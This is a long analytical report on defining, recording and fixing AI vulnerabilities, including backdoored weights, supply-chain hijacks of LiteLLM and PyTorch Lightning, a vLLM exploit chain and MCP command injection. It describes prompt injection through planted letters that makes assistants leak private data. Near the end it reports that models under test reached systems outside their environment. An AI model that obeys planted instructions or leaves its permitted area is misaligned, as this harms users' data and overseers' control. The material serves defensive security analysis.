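
The effort needed to detect the same backdoored weights depends on what the firm already knows. If it knows nothing about the model, it may need thousands of tests and still miss the trigger. If someone has already identified the file as malicious, the firm only needs to compare checksums.

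A similar change happens with ordinary software. Cyata's researcher found the LangChain flaw by reading code and reasoning about where untrusted data might go, but a firm can now check for it by looking up a version number. Yang and colleagues describe evidence as a property of each layer, but it seems to depend just as much on whether someone is discovering a flaw or checking for a known one.

Their own tool shows some of this mixing. Of its 1,443 rules for recognising vulnerable infrastructure, 87 apply whenever the scanner identifies a product, without checking its version. The tool labels these findings "inferred", because they show only that the product is known to have a problem. But when it tests an assistant's behaviour, it sometimes plants a unique marker and checks whether the marker turns up where it shouldn't, so the result depends on something close to a simple match instead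 of on judgement.

The argument therefore strongly supports separate tests but only weakly supports separate classes of vulnerability. It does help the narrow definition somewhat, because no version number can show whether a model is generally susceptible to jailbreaks, and better records won't change that. But Yang and colleagues treat all four layers as one AI attack surface and conclude that a single testing method can't cover it, which is fully compatible with the broad definition.

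### Which cases need two labels

The model file that runs code and the open server are clearly pipeline problems, because the firm can fix both without changing the weights. The firm and its supplier may still disagree about whether the open server was a vulnerability. The backdoored weights are just as clearly a model flaw once they reach the firm. They need a second label only if the investigation finds an upstream flaw that let the backdoor in.

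The LangChain attack needs two labels when it comes through a hostile letter, because it combines a model's learned tendency with a framework flaw. A record of only the framework flaw would miss other attacks that use the same tendency, and users might not install the framework update if the record listed only prompt injection. The memory fault is a single hardware flaw, but its record should also mention the effect on models, because the people who run them may not otherwise realise that a memory setting can determine whether their model works. The CVE working group's proposed AI tag could flag this effect without moving the flaw into a different category.

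| | Model file runs code | Backdoored weights | Framework mishandles model output | Memory fault changes weights | Open server |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Where does the defect sit?** | Loading library or file format | Weights | Framework, and the model's tendency to obey text | GPU memory | Server settings |
| **How does the attack work?** | Loading the file calls a harmful function | A trigger brings out learned behaviour | Prompt injection, then unsafe deserialization | Repeated memory access flips a bit | A stranger connects without a password |
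| **What does it harm?** | Anything the code can reach | The model's answers | Passwords and API keys | The running model's accuracy | Secrecy of conversations and private weights |
| **Who can repair it?** | Library maintainers | Model developer; the firm can switch models | Framework maintainers; the model's developer can reduce the tendency | Hardware maker; the cloud company can change settings | Server supplier or the firm's administrator |
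| **Narrow definition** | Not an AI vulnerability | AI vulnerability | Only the model's tendency counts | Not an AI vulnerability | Not an AI vulnerability |
| **Broad definition** | AI vulnerability | AI vulnerability | Both flaws count | AI vulnerability | AI vulnerability if the product shipped open; otherwise an unsafe setting |
| **Component rule** | Record against the library | Possible exception: record against the weights | Record against the framework | Record against the hardware, if the rule extends that far | Record against the server if it shipped open |

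## Where recorded flaws and attacks have been found

Besides classifying flaws, the firm with the document assistant needs to know which kind it is likely to meet. If most problems start in the pipeline, a team that tests only the model will miss most of them. The public record of flaws and attacks is the obvious evidence, but what gets recorded depends partly on the definitions in dispute.

### AI flaws in the CVE register

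Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, searched about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025 for flaws connected with AI. A system of AI agents sorted the records into three categories: no connection with AI, traditional vulnerabilities in the AI supply chain, and adversarial AI. The system used an actor-critic pattern, which generally means that one agent proposes an answer and another checks it. It then matched the adversarial records with the attack types in the NIST taxonomy. The record counts below are approximate because they are calculated from the percentages.

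| Category | Share of all records | Number of records | Share of AI-relevant records |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI supply chain | 1.05% | 1,340 | 67% |
| Adversarial AI | 0.52% | 670 | 33% |
| Both | 1.57% | 2,010 | 100% |

By this count, ordinary flaws in AI software outnumber adversarial ones by two to one. Maugeri's summary of the study gives no error rate, but even a low one would matter because the categories are so small. If the system wrongly labelled 0.5% of the roughly 126,000 unrelated records as adversarial, it would add about 630 false entries, nearly as many as the category contains.

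Maugeri also found that people began to disclose more adversarial flaws in 2024 and that some of NIST's attack types are still underrepresented. Maugeri sees these gaps as a reason for more research and more detailed reports, not as evidence that the attacks are rare.

### The same flaw in separately written software

Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at the supply-chain side in *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra*. They collected 688 GitHub repositories of software for training models, running them and connecting them to tools, and 251 vulnerabilities disclosed since January 2024. The public reports for 232 of these vulnerabilities explained what triggers the flaw.

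The same kinds of trigger recurred across projects. Nine vulnerabilities across five projects involved unsafe loading of model files. Another 11, across seven projects, let an attacker choose a web address for the server to fetch, which can expose machines that only the server can reach. In four projects, the researchers found 16 ways to exhaust a server's resources through its public interface.

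Developers can repeat a flaw without copying code, because their projects do the same jobs. For example, LLaMA-Factory and ms-swift both let users fine-tune a model through a web page and give the location of an adapter, a small file of extra weights that adjusts an existing model. LLaMA-Factory passed this location to code that opened the file with PyTorch's loading function, so an attacker could give the location of a malicious file on a model hub and run code on the server. The ms-swift program put the location into a command and ran the command separately, but that command eventually called the same PyTorch function without a safety check. A scanner that traced function calls from the web page to the loader could not have followed them past the command.

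This weakens one argument for the narrow definition, which is that attacks transfer between separately built models in a way that ordinary exploits don't transfer between separately written programs. An attacker could probably use one malicious adapter against both LLaMA-Factory and ms-swift, much as one altered picture can fool two classifiers. Both programs depend on PyTorch, though, so they aren't entirely separate.

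Dong and colleagues then built a tool, INFRASCOPE, to search for such repeats. Its language-model agents work out what triggers a known vulnerability, find the parts of another project that do a similar job, and try to confirm each suspected vulnerability by building a working attack. Given eight known vulnerabilities and 20 projects to search, it reported 31 candidates, 24 of them real. Together with a separate study of the agent framework OpenClaw, the work found more than 20 previously unknown vulnerabilities. When the paper came out, maintainers had acknowledged 11 of these and four had CVE identifiers, so a search of the CVE register would have missed most of them.

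All 251 disclosed vulnerabilities came from only 18 projects. The hundreds of other projects probably had flaws that went unrecorded because fewer people had examined them. The number of projects is also growing quickly. The researchers' collection includes 124 that began in 2023 and 262 that began in 2025, so part of any rise in recorded flaws may reflect the amount of new software.

### The LiteLLM hijack of March 2026

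Two hijacks from 2026 show what attackers did with access to AI software. In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), trace the first to the system that tested and published the LiteLLM library. All its steps ran in one shared environment, where the credentials for publishing releases were always available. One step ran the security scanner Trivy, which the project had not pinned to a known version. When attackers compromised Trivy, the scan ran their code, which could read the credentials.

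According to LiteLLM, the attackers then seem to have uploaded the two altered versions to PyPI, bypassing the official release process. They did not change the source code on GitHub, and the project's official container image was safe because it locked its components to specific versions. The malicious code looked for cloud credentials, database passwords, SSH keys (which give access to remote machines) and tokens that control clusters of servers. The project told affected users to treat every credential on the machine as stolen.

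The project's estimate that the versions were online for about 40 minutes is probably too low. PyPI's incident report on LiteLLM and the telephony library Telnyx gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. The first user report arrived after 1 hour and 19 minutes, and PyPI acted 1 hour and 12 minutes later. PyPI is the better source because it runs the index and breaks its figure down into steps.

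Users also had trouble warning each other. FutureSearch, which first reported the attack to PyPI, describes in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) how hundreds of bots flooded the public discussion on GitHub. The owner's account closed the discussion as "not planned", and FutureSearch thought an attacker had very likely taken over the account.

PyPI recorded more than 119,000 downloads of the altered versions. LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 installations a minute, or roughly 258,000 while the versions were available, so nearly half of the usual installations seem to have fetched whatever version was newest. Not every download represents a victim, because mirrors of PyPI download every package automatically, sometimes more than once, according to a commenter in *liteLLM compromised?*, a thread on a Python community forum.

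The campaign also targeted software outside AI. Datadog Security Labs describes it moving through Trivy, the JavaScript package registry npm and the security company Checkmarx before it reached LiteLLM, and then hitting Telnyx three days later. The attackers used much the same method on Telnyx's telephone library as on LiteLLM, a library for language models. A supporter of the narrow definition would expect this.

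### The PyTorch Lightning hijack of April 2026

PyTorch Lightning is a framework for training neural networks, so it is closer to the model than LiteLLM is. On 30 April 2026, someone published two malicious versions of its "lightning" package, 2.6.2 and 2.6.3. Snyk's *lightning PyPI Compromise* (2026) explains that the malicious code ran as soon as a program imported the library. It started a hidden background process, downloaded software for running JavaScript, and used that to run a large credential stealer while the framework kept working normally.

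The stealer looked for GitHub tokens, npm tokens and cloud credentials. With a stolen GitHub token, it could add files to the victim's repositories under the name "claude", making the changes look like the work of Anthropic's coding assistant. Other code could spread the malware through the victim's npm packages.

How the attackers got in is less certain than in the LiteLLM case. Lightning AI, the company behind the framework, still listed the cause as under investigation on 12 May, in the advisory reproduced in OSV's *Compromise of PyTorch Lightning PyPI Package Versions* (2026). Snyk thinks the attackers almost certainly had a long-lived publishing token. The project's release system had tried and failed to publish 2.6.2 in March and had no record of 2.6.3, so someone probably uploaded both versions directly. Safety, another security company, agrees in *Anatomy of the Lightning PyPI compromise*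 that the evidence fits the use of valid credentials outside the normal process, but cautions that it doesn't prove where the credentials came from.

Automated scanners detected the malicious versions about 18 minutes after publication, and PyPI had quarantined the package by the time Snyk published its analysis that day. In between, users posted four warnings on GitHub, and a project account closed each one within 15 minutes. A maintainer first replied about an hour after the first warning.

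No account of either hijack reports that the attackers changed a model. They probably could have done so with Lightning, because the programs that train models import the library and would have run any code in it. A backdoor planted this way would have remained in the weights after users removed the package. Lightning AI told users to replace their credentials, rebuild affected systems and go back to version 2.6.1. It didn't tell them to check models they had trained with the malicious versions, perhaps because investigators had found no sign of tampering.

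The Lightning hijack has its own identifier, CVE-2026-44484, but PyPI's incident report on the LiteLLM hijack cites PYSEC-2026-2, an entry in a database of Python advisories, and gives no CVE identifier. A count of CVE records could therefore include one attack and miss the other, although the attackers did much the same thing in both. The Lightning entry may also mislead people, because OSV lists the affected package as "pytorch-lightning", an older package that Snyk considered clean.

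### Servers open to the internet

Attackers can use an open server without hijacking it. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, which are addresses where a server accepts requests. Only 2%, or about 740, had an HTTP authentication gate, which requires visitors to prove who they are before the web server answers.

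Mysterium sells privacy software, and its count is weaker evidence than an academic survey with a published method. Some of the endpoints may be public on purpose, some may have a login inside the application, and others may be decoys that researchers set up to study attackers. The count is best taken as a rough indication that open AI servers are common, and it doesn't show how many attackers have broken into.

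Wallarm, a company that sells protection for APIs (the interfaces through which programs send each other requests), also found weak controls in a different set of systems. In its 2024 data, outsiders could reach 57% of AI-powered APIs, and 89% relied on insecure authentication, such as keys that never change.

Many of these exposures would never appear in the CVE register because it excludes unsafe settings that an administrator chose against the manual's advice. The register therefore misses some pipeline failures as well as model-level flaws.

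### How many AI vulnerabilities there were in 2024

Wallarm also counted 439 AI-related CVEs in 2024, up 1,025% from the year before, and tied nearly 99% of them to APIs. Another security company, Fluency Security, counted four for the same year in *State of AI Vulnerability 2025* (2025). Fluency objects that Wallarm included almost any flaw near an API, whether or not it involved a model, a framework or behaviour specific to AI. It attributes the high total to marketing.

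The highest of the three counts comes from *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, a report from the security company Trend Micro by Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues. It gives 2,130 AI-related CVEs for 2025, up 34.6% from the year before, which implies about 1,580 for 2024. All three counts cover the same year, so most of the difference must come from what each company counted as AI-related.

Fluency's complaint is partly fair. Almost all modern software communicates through APIs, so a flaw in one may have little to do with AI, and it's no surprise that a company selling API security found API flaws. But Fluency's own definition is inconsistent. All four of its vulnerabilities for 2024 involved prompt injection, which suggests a definition close to the narrow one. Only three of the 13 entries on its 2025 list involve prompt injection. The others include a flaw in NVIDIA's software for running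 containers, a script-injection bug in a WordPress plugin, and a crash in ASUS AI Suite 3, a utility for adjusting a computer's motherboard.

If flaws like these count in 2025, the total for 2024 should be far higher than four. Dong and colleagues found 251 disclosed vulnerabilities in just 18 AI projects from January 2024 onwards, though some may not have CVE identifiers. Fluency's figures are therefore poor evidence for its conclusion that AI vulnerabilities are moving from prompts into the surrounding infrastructure. Fluency may be right, but the apparent shift could come entirely from a looser definition in 2025.

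The disagreement also affects the larger studies. The figures from Girnus and colleagues for 2024 and 2025 add up to about 3,700, while Maugeri found roughly 2,010 AI-relevant records in a period that began in 2021. Such a total means little without the rule used to produce it, and that rule has to stay the same for a growth rate to mean much.

High totals are also weak evidence of attacks. *The AI CVE exploitation evidence story*, by the security company Expel, reports evidence of exploitation for 4.2%, or about 53, of more than 1,250 CVEs from 50 AI vendors. Expel counted signs of risk as well as observed attacks, so attackers may have exploited fewer.

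### Model-level flaws that leave no record

The CVE register can't show how common model-level flaws are, because it was built for flaws in products, and flaws in learned behaviour fit its rules badly, as NVIDIA's argument illustrates. When the register does include such a flaw, the record often names an application. In 2024, for example, LangChain received a CVE for a component that uses a language model to turn questions into database queries. Hostile text could make the model write a harmful query, which the component then ran. Black Kite's *The AI Factor* lists a similar record against Microsoft 365 Copilot for EchoLeak, an attack in which text planted in the assistant's context could extract private data without the user clicking anything.

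These records can count as software flaws or as attacks on AI, depending on how someone sorts them. Maugeri's adversarial category presumably includes many of them, since the study matched that category to a taxonomy of attacks. So even the 0.52% is not a count of flaws recorded against models.

It is also unclear how to count model-level flaws. The 16 ways to exhaust a server's resources are separate mistakes, each with its own fix, but a tendency to follow planted instructions could count as one flaw overall, one per model, or one per successful wording. The two-to-one ratio in Maugeri's study therefore can't show that pipeline flaws are twice as common as model-level flaws.

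Poisoned weights may not appear in any record. After the March hijack, LiteLLM could give users a file name and two web addresses to search for, and anyone who found them knew something was wrong. A backdoored model leaves no such traces, and the 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments would be very hard to notice in a web-sized training set.

People who find a model-level flaw may have nowhere to report it. In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) found that 36% of 264 AI vendors offered no channel for reports and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI-related risks. AVID, a register made for AI flaws, has not filled this gap. Krawczyk and colleagues found only 40 public vulnerability entries in it, 13 from 2022 and 27 from 2023. AVID depends on contributors and concentrates on flaws that arise during model development, so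 the small number probably reflects how few people submit reports.

### Attacks on models outside research

Records of attacks could avoid some of these problems, since an attack can become known even if no register accepts the flaw behind it. There is some evidence that people attack learned behaviour outside laboratories. The NIST taxonomy includes a real case in which attackers cropped or blurred fraudulent web pages to get past a commercial detector. *Position* (2024), a paper on the gap between AI security and established vulnerability disclosure, also notes that people can collect text-based attacks on language models from the internet. Many people evidently write and share such prompts, but a shared prompt doesn't show that anyone suffered harm.

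Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025) list 93 distinct threats to machine learning in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*. They took 26 from what they describe as real-world incidents in MITRE ATLAS, 12 from the AI Incident Database and 55 from research papers. Each threat is a type of attack, so the list doesn't show how often any of them happened. The AI Incident Database also includes harm that nobody intended.

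The researchers used a language model to extract much of this information from more than 300 articles, and some of the results should be read with care. For example, the paper gives GPT-2, a language model, as an example of a convolutional neural network, which is a different design used mainly for images. In the machine-learning repositories it examined, the most frequent problems were denial of service, poor checking of inputs and buffer overflows, all of which occur in any kind of software.

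For the two hijacks, investigators could publish version numbers, times and lists of what the malicious code tried to steal. Reports of attacks on learned behaviour are seldom that detailed, perhaps partly because these attacks are hard to recognise afterwards. If a landlord's letter caused the document assistant to forward a lease, the firm's logs would show an authorised program sending an email from the correct account, and the firm might well record it as an employee's mistake.

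## Who can repair a flaw and who answers for it

If the firm traces a forwarded lease to the landlord's letter, it still has to find someone who can prevent a repeat. It could ask the model's developer for better weights, the maintainers of its framework for a fix, or its own programmers for a stricter email tool. Each can change something the others can't, and the people best able to address a flaw are not always the ones blamed.

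### Patching, retraining and containment

Repairing a flaw in a library can be slow, but the steps are familiar:

1. Someone reports the flaw, and the maintainers find the lines that are wrong or missing.
2. They change the code, add a test that repeats the attack, and release a new version with an advisory.
3. Other projects that include the library switch to the new version and release updates of their own.
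4. Whoever runs the software installs the update and restarts the service.
5. The security team checks the version number.

The third and fourth steps can take months, and the firm remains as exposed as before until they are complete. But the maintainers only have to fix the flaw once, and everyone who installs the update gets the fix. The flaw then stays fixed unless a later change brings it back.

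If a model obeys hostile instructions planted in letters, its developer has no faulty line of code to correct. The developer can instead train the model further on such letters, each paired with the response the model should have given. Training can also change behaviour unintentionally, so the developer has to check that the model still follows employees' real instructions. Deployers then have to test the new weights in their own applications. Even if all this goes well, a differently worded attack may still work, and the flaw may return in the developer's next model or when a firm fine-tunes its own copy.

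How quickly the new weights reach people depends on who runs the model. A developer that hosts the model can switch every customer to the new weights at once, which is faster than most library updates. If the weights are public, the developer can only publish another file. The old copies keep working, and nobody can recall them.

A filter is a separate program that checks each letter before the model reads it, or checks the model's output, without changing the weights. Filtering is much quicker than retraining, but it misses some hostile letters and stops some harmless ones. Suppose the firm receives 100,000 letters a year, ten of them hostile, and its filter stops nine of the ten and 1% of the harmless letters. Staff would have to go through about 1,000 stopped letters to find the nine hostile ones, and the tenth would still reach the model. Published defences against prompt injection have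 generally done much worse against attackers who adapt to them than in their designers' own tests.

Containment, such as a list of approved addresses for the email tool, limits what a successful hostile letter can do. The firm's programmers can add it without help from the model's developer, and it is as dependable as a library patch because ordinary code enforces it. However, it prevents only the harms that someone thought of, and it makes the assistant less useful to an employee who needs to write to a new landlord.

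### What "unpatchable" meant in 2023

In July 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, security specialists met to discuss how flaws in AI systems differ from familiar software flaws. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a Stanford programme on technology policy held the workshop. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) reports the participants' conclusions.

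They claimed that fixing a flaw in a model might require expensive retraining, make the model worse at its ordinary work, or not be feasible at all. They expected organisations to reduce the risk more often than they removed the flaw, and to leave some systems online with known flaws. This was a good prediction, as firms now routinely use assistants that they know a hostile document might fool.

Musser and colleagues also pointed out that a flaw may exist in only some versions of a model. Some organisations retrain continuously on new data, and others adapt a central model separately for many devices. An attack or a fix that works on one version may fail on another. A developer who repairs the central model therefore can't promise that a firm's fine-tuned copy is safe.

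Other parts of the workshop's account are more dated. Most of the attacks it considered had happened in research settings, and its example of an unclear case was someone wearing sunglasses, who might be attacking a face-recognition system or just keeping the sun out of their eyes. The participants compared AI mainly with operating systems, servers and applications, and recognised that flaws in hardware or industrial equipment might resemble AI flaws more closely. For example, no update can repair the chip in GPUs that have a memory fault. Difficulty of repair is therefore a poor way to define an AI vulnerability, but it is a good reason to plan for flaws that will remain.

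For such flaws, the workshop advised deciding deliberately whether to take a system offline or run it with safeguards. The participants warned that removing a model from a complicated system can have effects that are hard to predict, which may tempt an organisation to leave the model running.

### One vLLM flaw and five parties who had to act

Even ordinary software flaws can be hard to repair when several parties own parts of the software. vLLM is an open-source inference server, the kind of program that runs the model in the document assistant. In February 2026, its maintainers disclosed an attack that let a stranger run commands on a server by sending it a link to a video.

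The attacker first sends a deliberately broken image, which causes an error in an image library called PIL. The affected versions of vLLM return the text of that error to the sender, including an address in the server's memory. Operating systems normally place a program's data at random locations so that an attacker who can corrupt memory doesn't know which location to target. According to MITRE's official record, *CVE-2026-22778* (2026), the leaked address reduced the possibilities from 4 billion to about eight.

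The attacker then sends the link. According to Corgea's *vLLM has RCE In Video Processing*, vLLM downloads the video and passes it to OpenCV, a library for working with images and video. OpenCV passes it to its own bundled copy of FFmpeg, which decodes it. A crafted field in the video makes the decoder write past the end of its allotted memory. The attacker uses this to replace the address of a clean-up function with the address of one that runs operating-system commands. When the decoder tries to release the memory, it runs the attacker's command.

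CVE-2026-22778 identifies the leak in vLLM. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) gives the title as "vLLM leaks a heap address when PIL throws an error" and lists a weakness type for sensitive information written to logs. The decoder's overflow, which lets the attacker take control, is a separate flaw that the attacker combines with the leak. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-5710*, however, lists both weaknesses in one entry and names FFmpeg, OpenCV, PIL and vLLM as affected products.

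The decoder's developers had to stop it from writing outside its memory. Two projects may have been responsible for that repair, because Corgea lists both FFmpeg and libopenjp2, an image library that accepted the crafted field. OpenCV then had to release a package containing a repaired decoder. An administrator who updated the server's main copy of FFmpeg would not have changed the copy inside OpenCV.

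vLLM's maintainers had to stop the server from sending memory addresses to strangers, and to make sure that it used a safe version of OpenCV. MITRE lists the vulnerability as fixed in vLLM 0.14.1. Hosts had to install that version and restart their servers. Until they could, Positive Technologies advised them to turn off video models or restrict access to the two addresses that accepted video links.

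According to the project's advisory, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-4R2X-XPJR-7CVV* (2026), vLLM requires no authentication by default, and the attack could work through one of those addresses even when the host had switched on API keys. A host who had followed the usual advice about open servers was therefore still exposed.

A deployer that rented the service could not make any of these changes, so it had to find out whether its provider ran an affected version with a video model and press the provider to update. The firm with the document assistant would have had less to worry about, because Corgea describes the default configuration as vulnerable when the server runs a video model, and the firm's model only needs to read text.

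Closing the leak did not repair the decoder. Another program that opened videos with the same version of OpenCV would still have the overflow, and a search for CVE-2026-22778 might not find it. Repairing only the decoder would have left a leak that could help someone exploit the next memory bug. Ideally, the component rule would produce a record for each flaw, with a note that attackers can combine them.

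The assessment attached to MITRE's record on 3 February listed no exploitation, so the case is more useful as an example of repair than of harm. Nobody had to retrain a model, and each change was routine work for the people responsible. Repair was difficult because the deployer depended on four other parties, some of which it had probably never heard of.

### Ray's job interface

Nobody seems to have disputed that vLLM had a flaw, but Ray's makers and the researchers who examined it disagreed about whether Ray had one. Ray is an open-source framework for spreading machine-learning work across a group of computers. Users submit jobs through an interface, and a job can contain any code. In the versions that researchers examined in 2023, anyone who could reach this interface could submit a job without logging in. The CVE register lists the problem as CVE-2023-48022 and marks it as disputed.

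Anyscale, the company behind Ray, argued that the framework is meant to run code. It told users in its documentation to keep Ray on a strictly controlled network, so it considered securing that network the user's job. A login might also give people false confidence, since someone allowed to submit any code can do almost anything on the machines.

Researchers replied that many users had not kept Ray on a controlled network, and that a framework this powerful should at least check who is submitting a job. The dispute also affected detection, because some security scanners ignore disputed records. In March 2024, the security company Oligo reported that attackers had been using exposed Ray clusters for months to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency. It reported another campaign in November 2025.

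The attacks show that the warning in the documentation did not protect enough people, but Anyscale could still be right about what Ray was designed to do. Both sides can argue from the CVE Program's exception for insecure defaults that are well documented and widely known. Anyscale's case is weakest on "widely known", because a researcher who starts a cluster for one experiment may never read the security page, and the people whose credentials are on the machines may not know that Ray is running.

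After Oligo's first report, Anyscale released a tool that checks whether a cluster is open to the internet. It could do that without conceding that Ray had a vulnerability. PyTorch went further and made weights-only loading the default. A maker can therefore make a default safer without first deciding whether to call the old one a vulnerability.

### The local transport of the Model Context Protocol

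The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic created it in late 2024 and donated it to a Linux Foundation body in December 2025. Under MCP, a "server" is a program that offers a tool, and a "client" is the part of the AI application that uses it. When both run on one computer, they can communicate through a local transport called stdio. The client then starts the server, using a command and a list of arguments from its settings.

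OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* argues that this is a critical flaw in the protocol. If an application lets outsiders influence those settings, they can replace the command that starts a tool with any other command. OX tried this on six live platforms and succeeded. In some AI frameworks, anyone who could open the web page for adding a tool could enter a command. OX also reports that in Windsurf, a coding editor, prompt injection could make a command run without the user clicking anything. That attack exploits both a model's learned tendency and the way the application starts its tools.

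OX accepts that this is not an ordinary coding error. It complains that the official software development kits (SDKs), which programmers use to build MCP applications, pass along any command they receive, so one design decision leads to the same flaw in many products. OX asked Anthropic to allow only commands from an approved list, or only those that a tool declares in advance. It argues that a single change of this kind would protect every downstream project.

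According to OX, Anthropic replied that the behaviour was expected, that the design was a secure default, and that developers were responsible for checking what they passed to it. The Model Context Protocol project explains on its security page that a malicious server can already run any code, because the user has chosen to run it, and that a malicious client already controls the server it started. The SDK is therefore not designed to protect either one from the other, and the project warns that the stdio transport "is not a sandbox". Anyone who runs a local server with reduced permissions has to enforce that separation themselves.

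This reasoning is sound for a client and a server that distrust each other, but OX's main examples involve a third person, a stranger whose command the owner of a web application never decided to run. The makers can still answer that the fault lies in the application, which put the stranger's text in a field for commands. Most programming languages have a function that runs operating-system commands, and if a website passes a visitor's text to it, people usually blame the website.

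The identifiers that OX lists follow this logic, because each one names a downstream product. The list has nine identifiers for ten products, since two products share one. OX marks three of the products as patched, including LiteLLM, one as having added a warning, and the other six only as reported. If those six makers haven't fixed the problem, that is a fair argument for a change upstream. But OX overstates how simple the change would be. Each product would still have to install the new SDK, and OX got around one listed product's list of approved commands by changing the arguments. A stricter command list might stop that, but it would also block more legitimate tools.

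OX sells software that detects this pattern, so it benefits from attention to the problem, while MCP's makers benefit from calling it someone else's mistake. The two sides are closer on what users should do. OX tells developers to treat outside settings as untrusted and to run MCP services in a sandbox. Cantina, another security company, notes that the MCP project itself warns in its guidance that local setup can run arbitrary code, and asks for explicit consent, transparency and sandboxing. The project also lists isolating stdio processes as a topic for its working groups, so it evidently thinks the design could be improved.

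The two disputes differ in who makes the risky choice. With Ray, the person who puts a cluster on the internet is usually the one who installed it and could have read the warning. With MCP, the developer of an application makes the choice, and the application's users may never know. "The user is responsible" is therefore a reasonable defence for MCP if "user" means the developer who used the SDK, but a weaker one if it means someone using the application.

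### What 272 experts thought

A survey can show where specialists tend to place responsibility, though it can't settle who is right in such disputes. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, questioned 272 AI experts in a Delphi study, in which participants give ratings anonymously, see how others answered and why, and can then revise their own. The study ran for three rounds in late 2025 and covered 24 risks, including AI security vulnerabilities, in which 103 participants said they had expertise.

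For nearly all the risks, the median expert rated developers of general-purpose models as highly or primarily responsible, and gave governments, regulators and standards bodies similar ratings. Infrastructure providers generally received lower ratings. Users and the wider public received moderate responsibility ratings at most, although the experts considered them the most vulnerable.

One participant called it "wrong-headed" to hold model developers primarily responsible for security vulnerabilities. The participant argued that the vulnerability is in the AI system, not the model, so whoever deploys the model has to manage the risk. The participant added that no system is expected to secure itself and credited this to Gödel, but his theorems are about what formal systems can prove, not about security. The stronger argument is that the deployer decides what a model is connected to. The document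 assistant's model can leak a lease by email only because the firm gave it an email tool.

Another participant traced the problem to the design of language models, which process the operator's text and the user's text in the same way. That participant thought only safeguards outside the model could help, and expected them to fail sometimes. This view supports the dissenter on where to make the repair, but it also suggests that the deployer is working around a problem someone else created.

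A comment about a related risk, the leaking of private information, offers the useful principle that each party should be responsible for what it controls. The commenter, who had worked for a deployer, pointed out that deployers choose the supplier, decide what the system logs and for how long, and set who can see what. By that standard, the firm is responsible for the email tool, and the developer is responsible for how often its model follows a stranger's instructions.

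The dissent and the majority also disagree less than they seem to when a developer hosts its own model. The dissenter accepted that such a company is also a deployer, so both views hold the same company responsible. They differ most over open-weight models, because a developer who publishes a model's weights has no control over the systems that people build around it.

The ratings are hard to apply to a particular flaw. Saeri and colleagues defined this risk to include vulnerabilities in AI systems, development tools and hardware, which is close to the broad definition. One rating therefore had to cover a model that obeys hostile letters, a hijacked library and a faulty memory chip. It also had to combine who ought to act, who can act and who contributes to the harm. In the vLLM case, these three questions have different answers for almost every party.

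Experts could rate two kinds of AI developer, deployers, infrastructure providers (defined as suppliers of computing, cloud services or data), governance bodies, users and affected people. The maintainers of vLLM, OpenCV and FFmpeg don't fit comfortably into any of these groups. Model developers may have been rated highly partly because experts had no better option for the people who make the software around models. The researchers see disagreement about responsibility as largely a matter of values, which more data would not resolve.

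### Grey zones in the supply chain

Saeri and colleagues warn that when many parties share responsibility, it can end up belonging to none of them. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a report by the British innovation company Plexal and GCSCC, a cybersecurity centre at Oxford University, identifies 11 "grey zones" of unclear control or accountability where this might happen. They include open-source dependencies, models rented through an API, outside data-labelling services and AI tools that staff use without permission.

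Responsibility for flaws can be unclear in the automated system that builds and publishes software. Different teams or vendors may maintain its stages, and it often downloads components without anyone looking at them. The LiteLLM hijack of March 2026 started in such a system. LiteLLM's maintainers could fix how the project used the Trivy scanner, but only Trivy's maintainers could secure the scanner itself.

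Fine-tuning makes responsibility hard to assign even when everyone is careful. Plexal and GCSCC describe an attack in which someone slips malicious examples into the data used to adapt a model after it has passed its safety checks. The developer and the firm that bought the model can both truthfully say that it passed, but the checks covered only the original version. The adapted version may go untested unless their contract names someone to test it.

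Only 18 people from 13 organisations answered the report's survey, so its figures are suggestive at best. Of these participants, 78% (about 14 people) said their organisation had limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain, and 28% (about five) reported changing vendors over trust or compliance problems. The report's examples are better evidence than these percentages because they describe arrangements that many firms would recognise.

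Plexal and GCSCC recommend security requirements in contracts and an inventory of everything that goes into an AI system. An inventory would have helped with the vLLM flaw only if it listed the decoder inside OpenCV. It also has to show who can repair a flaw, because a deployer who knows only that a server contains FFmpeg can't tell whether to wait for a fix from FFmpeg, OpenCV, vLLM or the host.

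### Misconfigured tests and the models in them

In 2026, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed incidents in which models being tested reached systems outside the test. Both companies attributed the incidents partly to misconfigured test environments.

That attribution means the company running the test had something it could repair immediately. Closing a route to the internet is much faster than retraining a model, and it protects outsiders from every model tested there afterwards. The attribution doesn't shift responsibility to anyone else, because a company that tests its own model is its developer, host and deployer.

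A missing barrier explains how a model reached an outside system, but not why it used that route. Many programs run in badly configured environments and never attack anything. If a model tends to go beyond its assigned task whenever it can, that tendency stays in the weights and could reappear at a customer whose network has a similar gap. But a model instructed to break into a practice network may have no evidence that one of the machines is real. In that case, its behaviour may be what the testers asked for, and the mistake may be almost entirely theirs.

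One way to find out would be to repeat the task in a properly isolated copy of the environment, with the permitted area clearly marked. If the model still left that area, the developer would have a model-level flaw to work on as well as a setting to correct. The word "partly" in the companies' explanations allows for this. If a record listed only the misconfiguration, other hosts would know to check their barriers, but deployers would have no reason to ask about the model.

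### A division of duties

The cases suggest a practical division of work based on what each party can change, though the legal duties may differ. "Defender" here means the security team, in-house or hired, that looks for attacks and responds to them. One organisation can have several roles. The firm with the document assistant has three, because it hosts, deploys and defends its own system.

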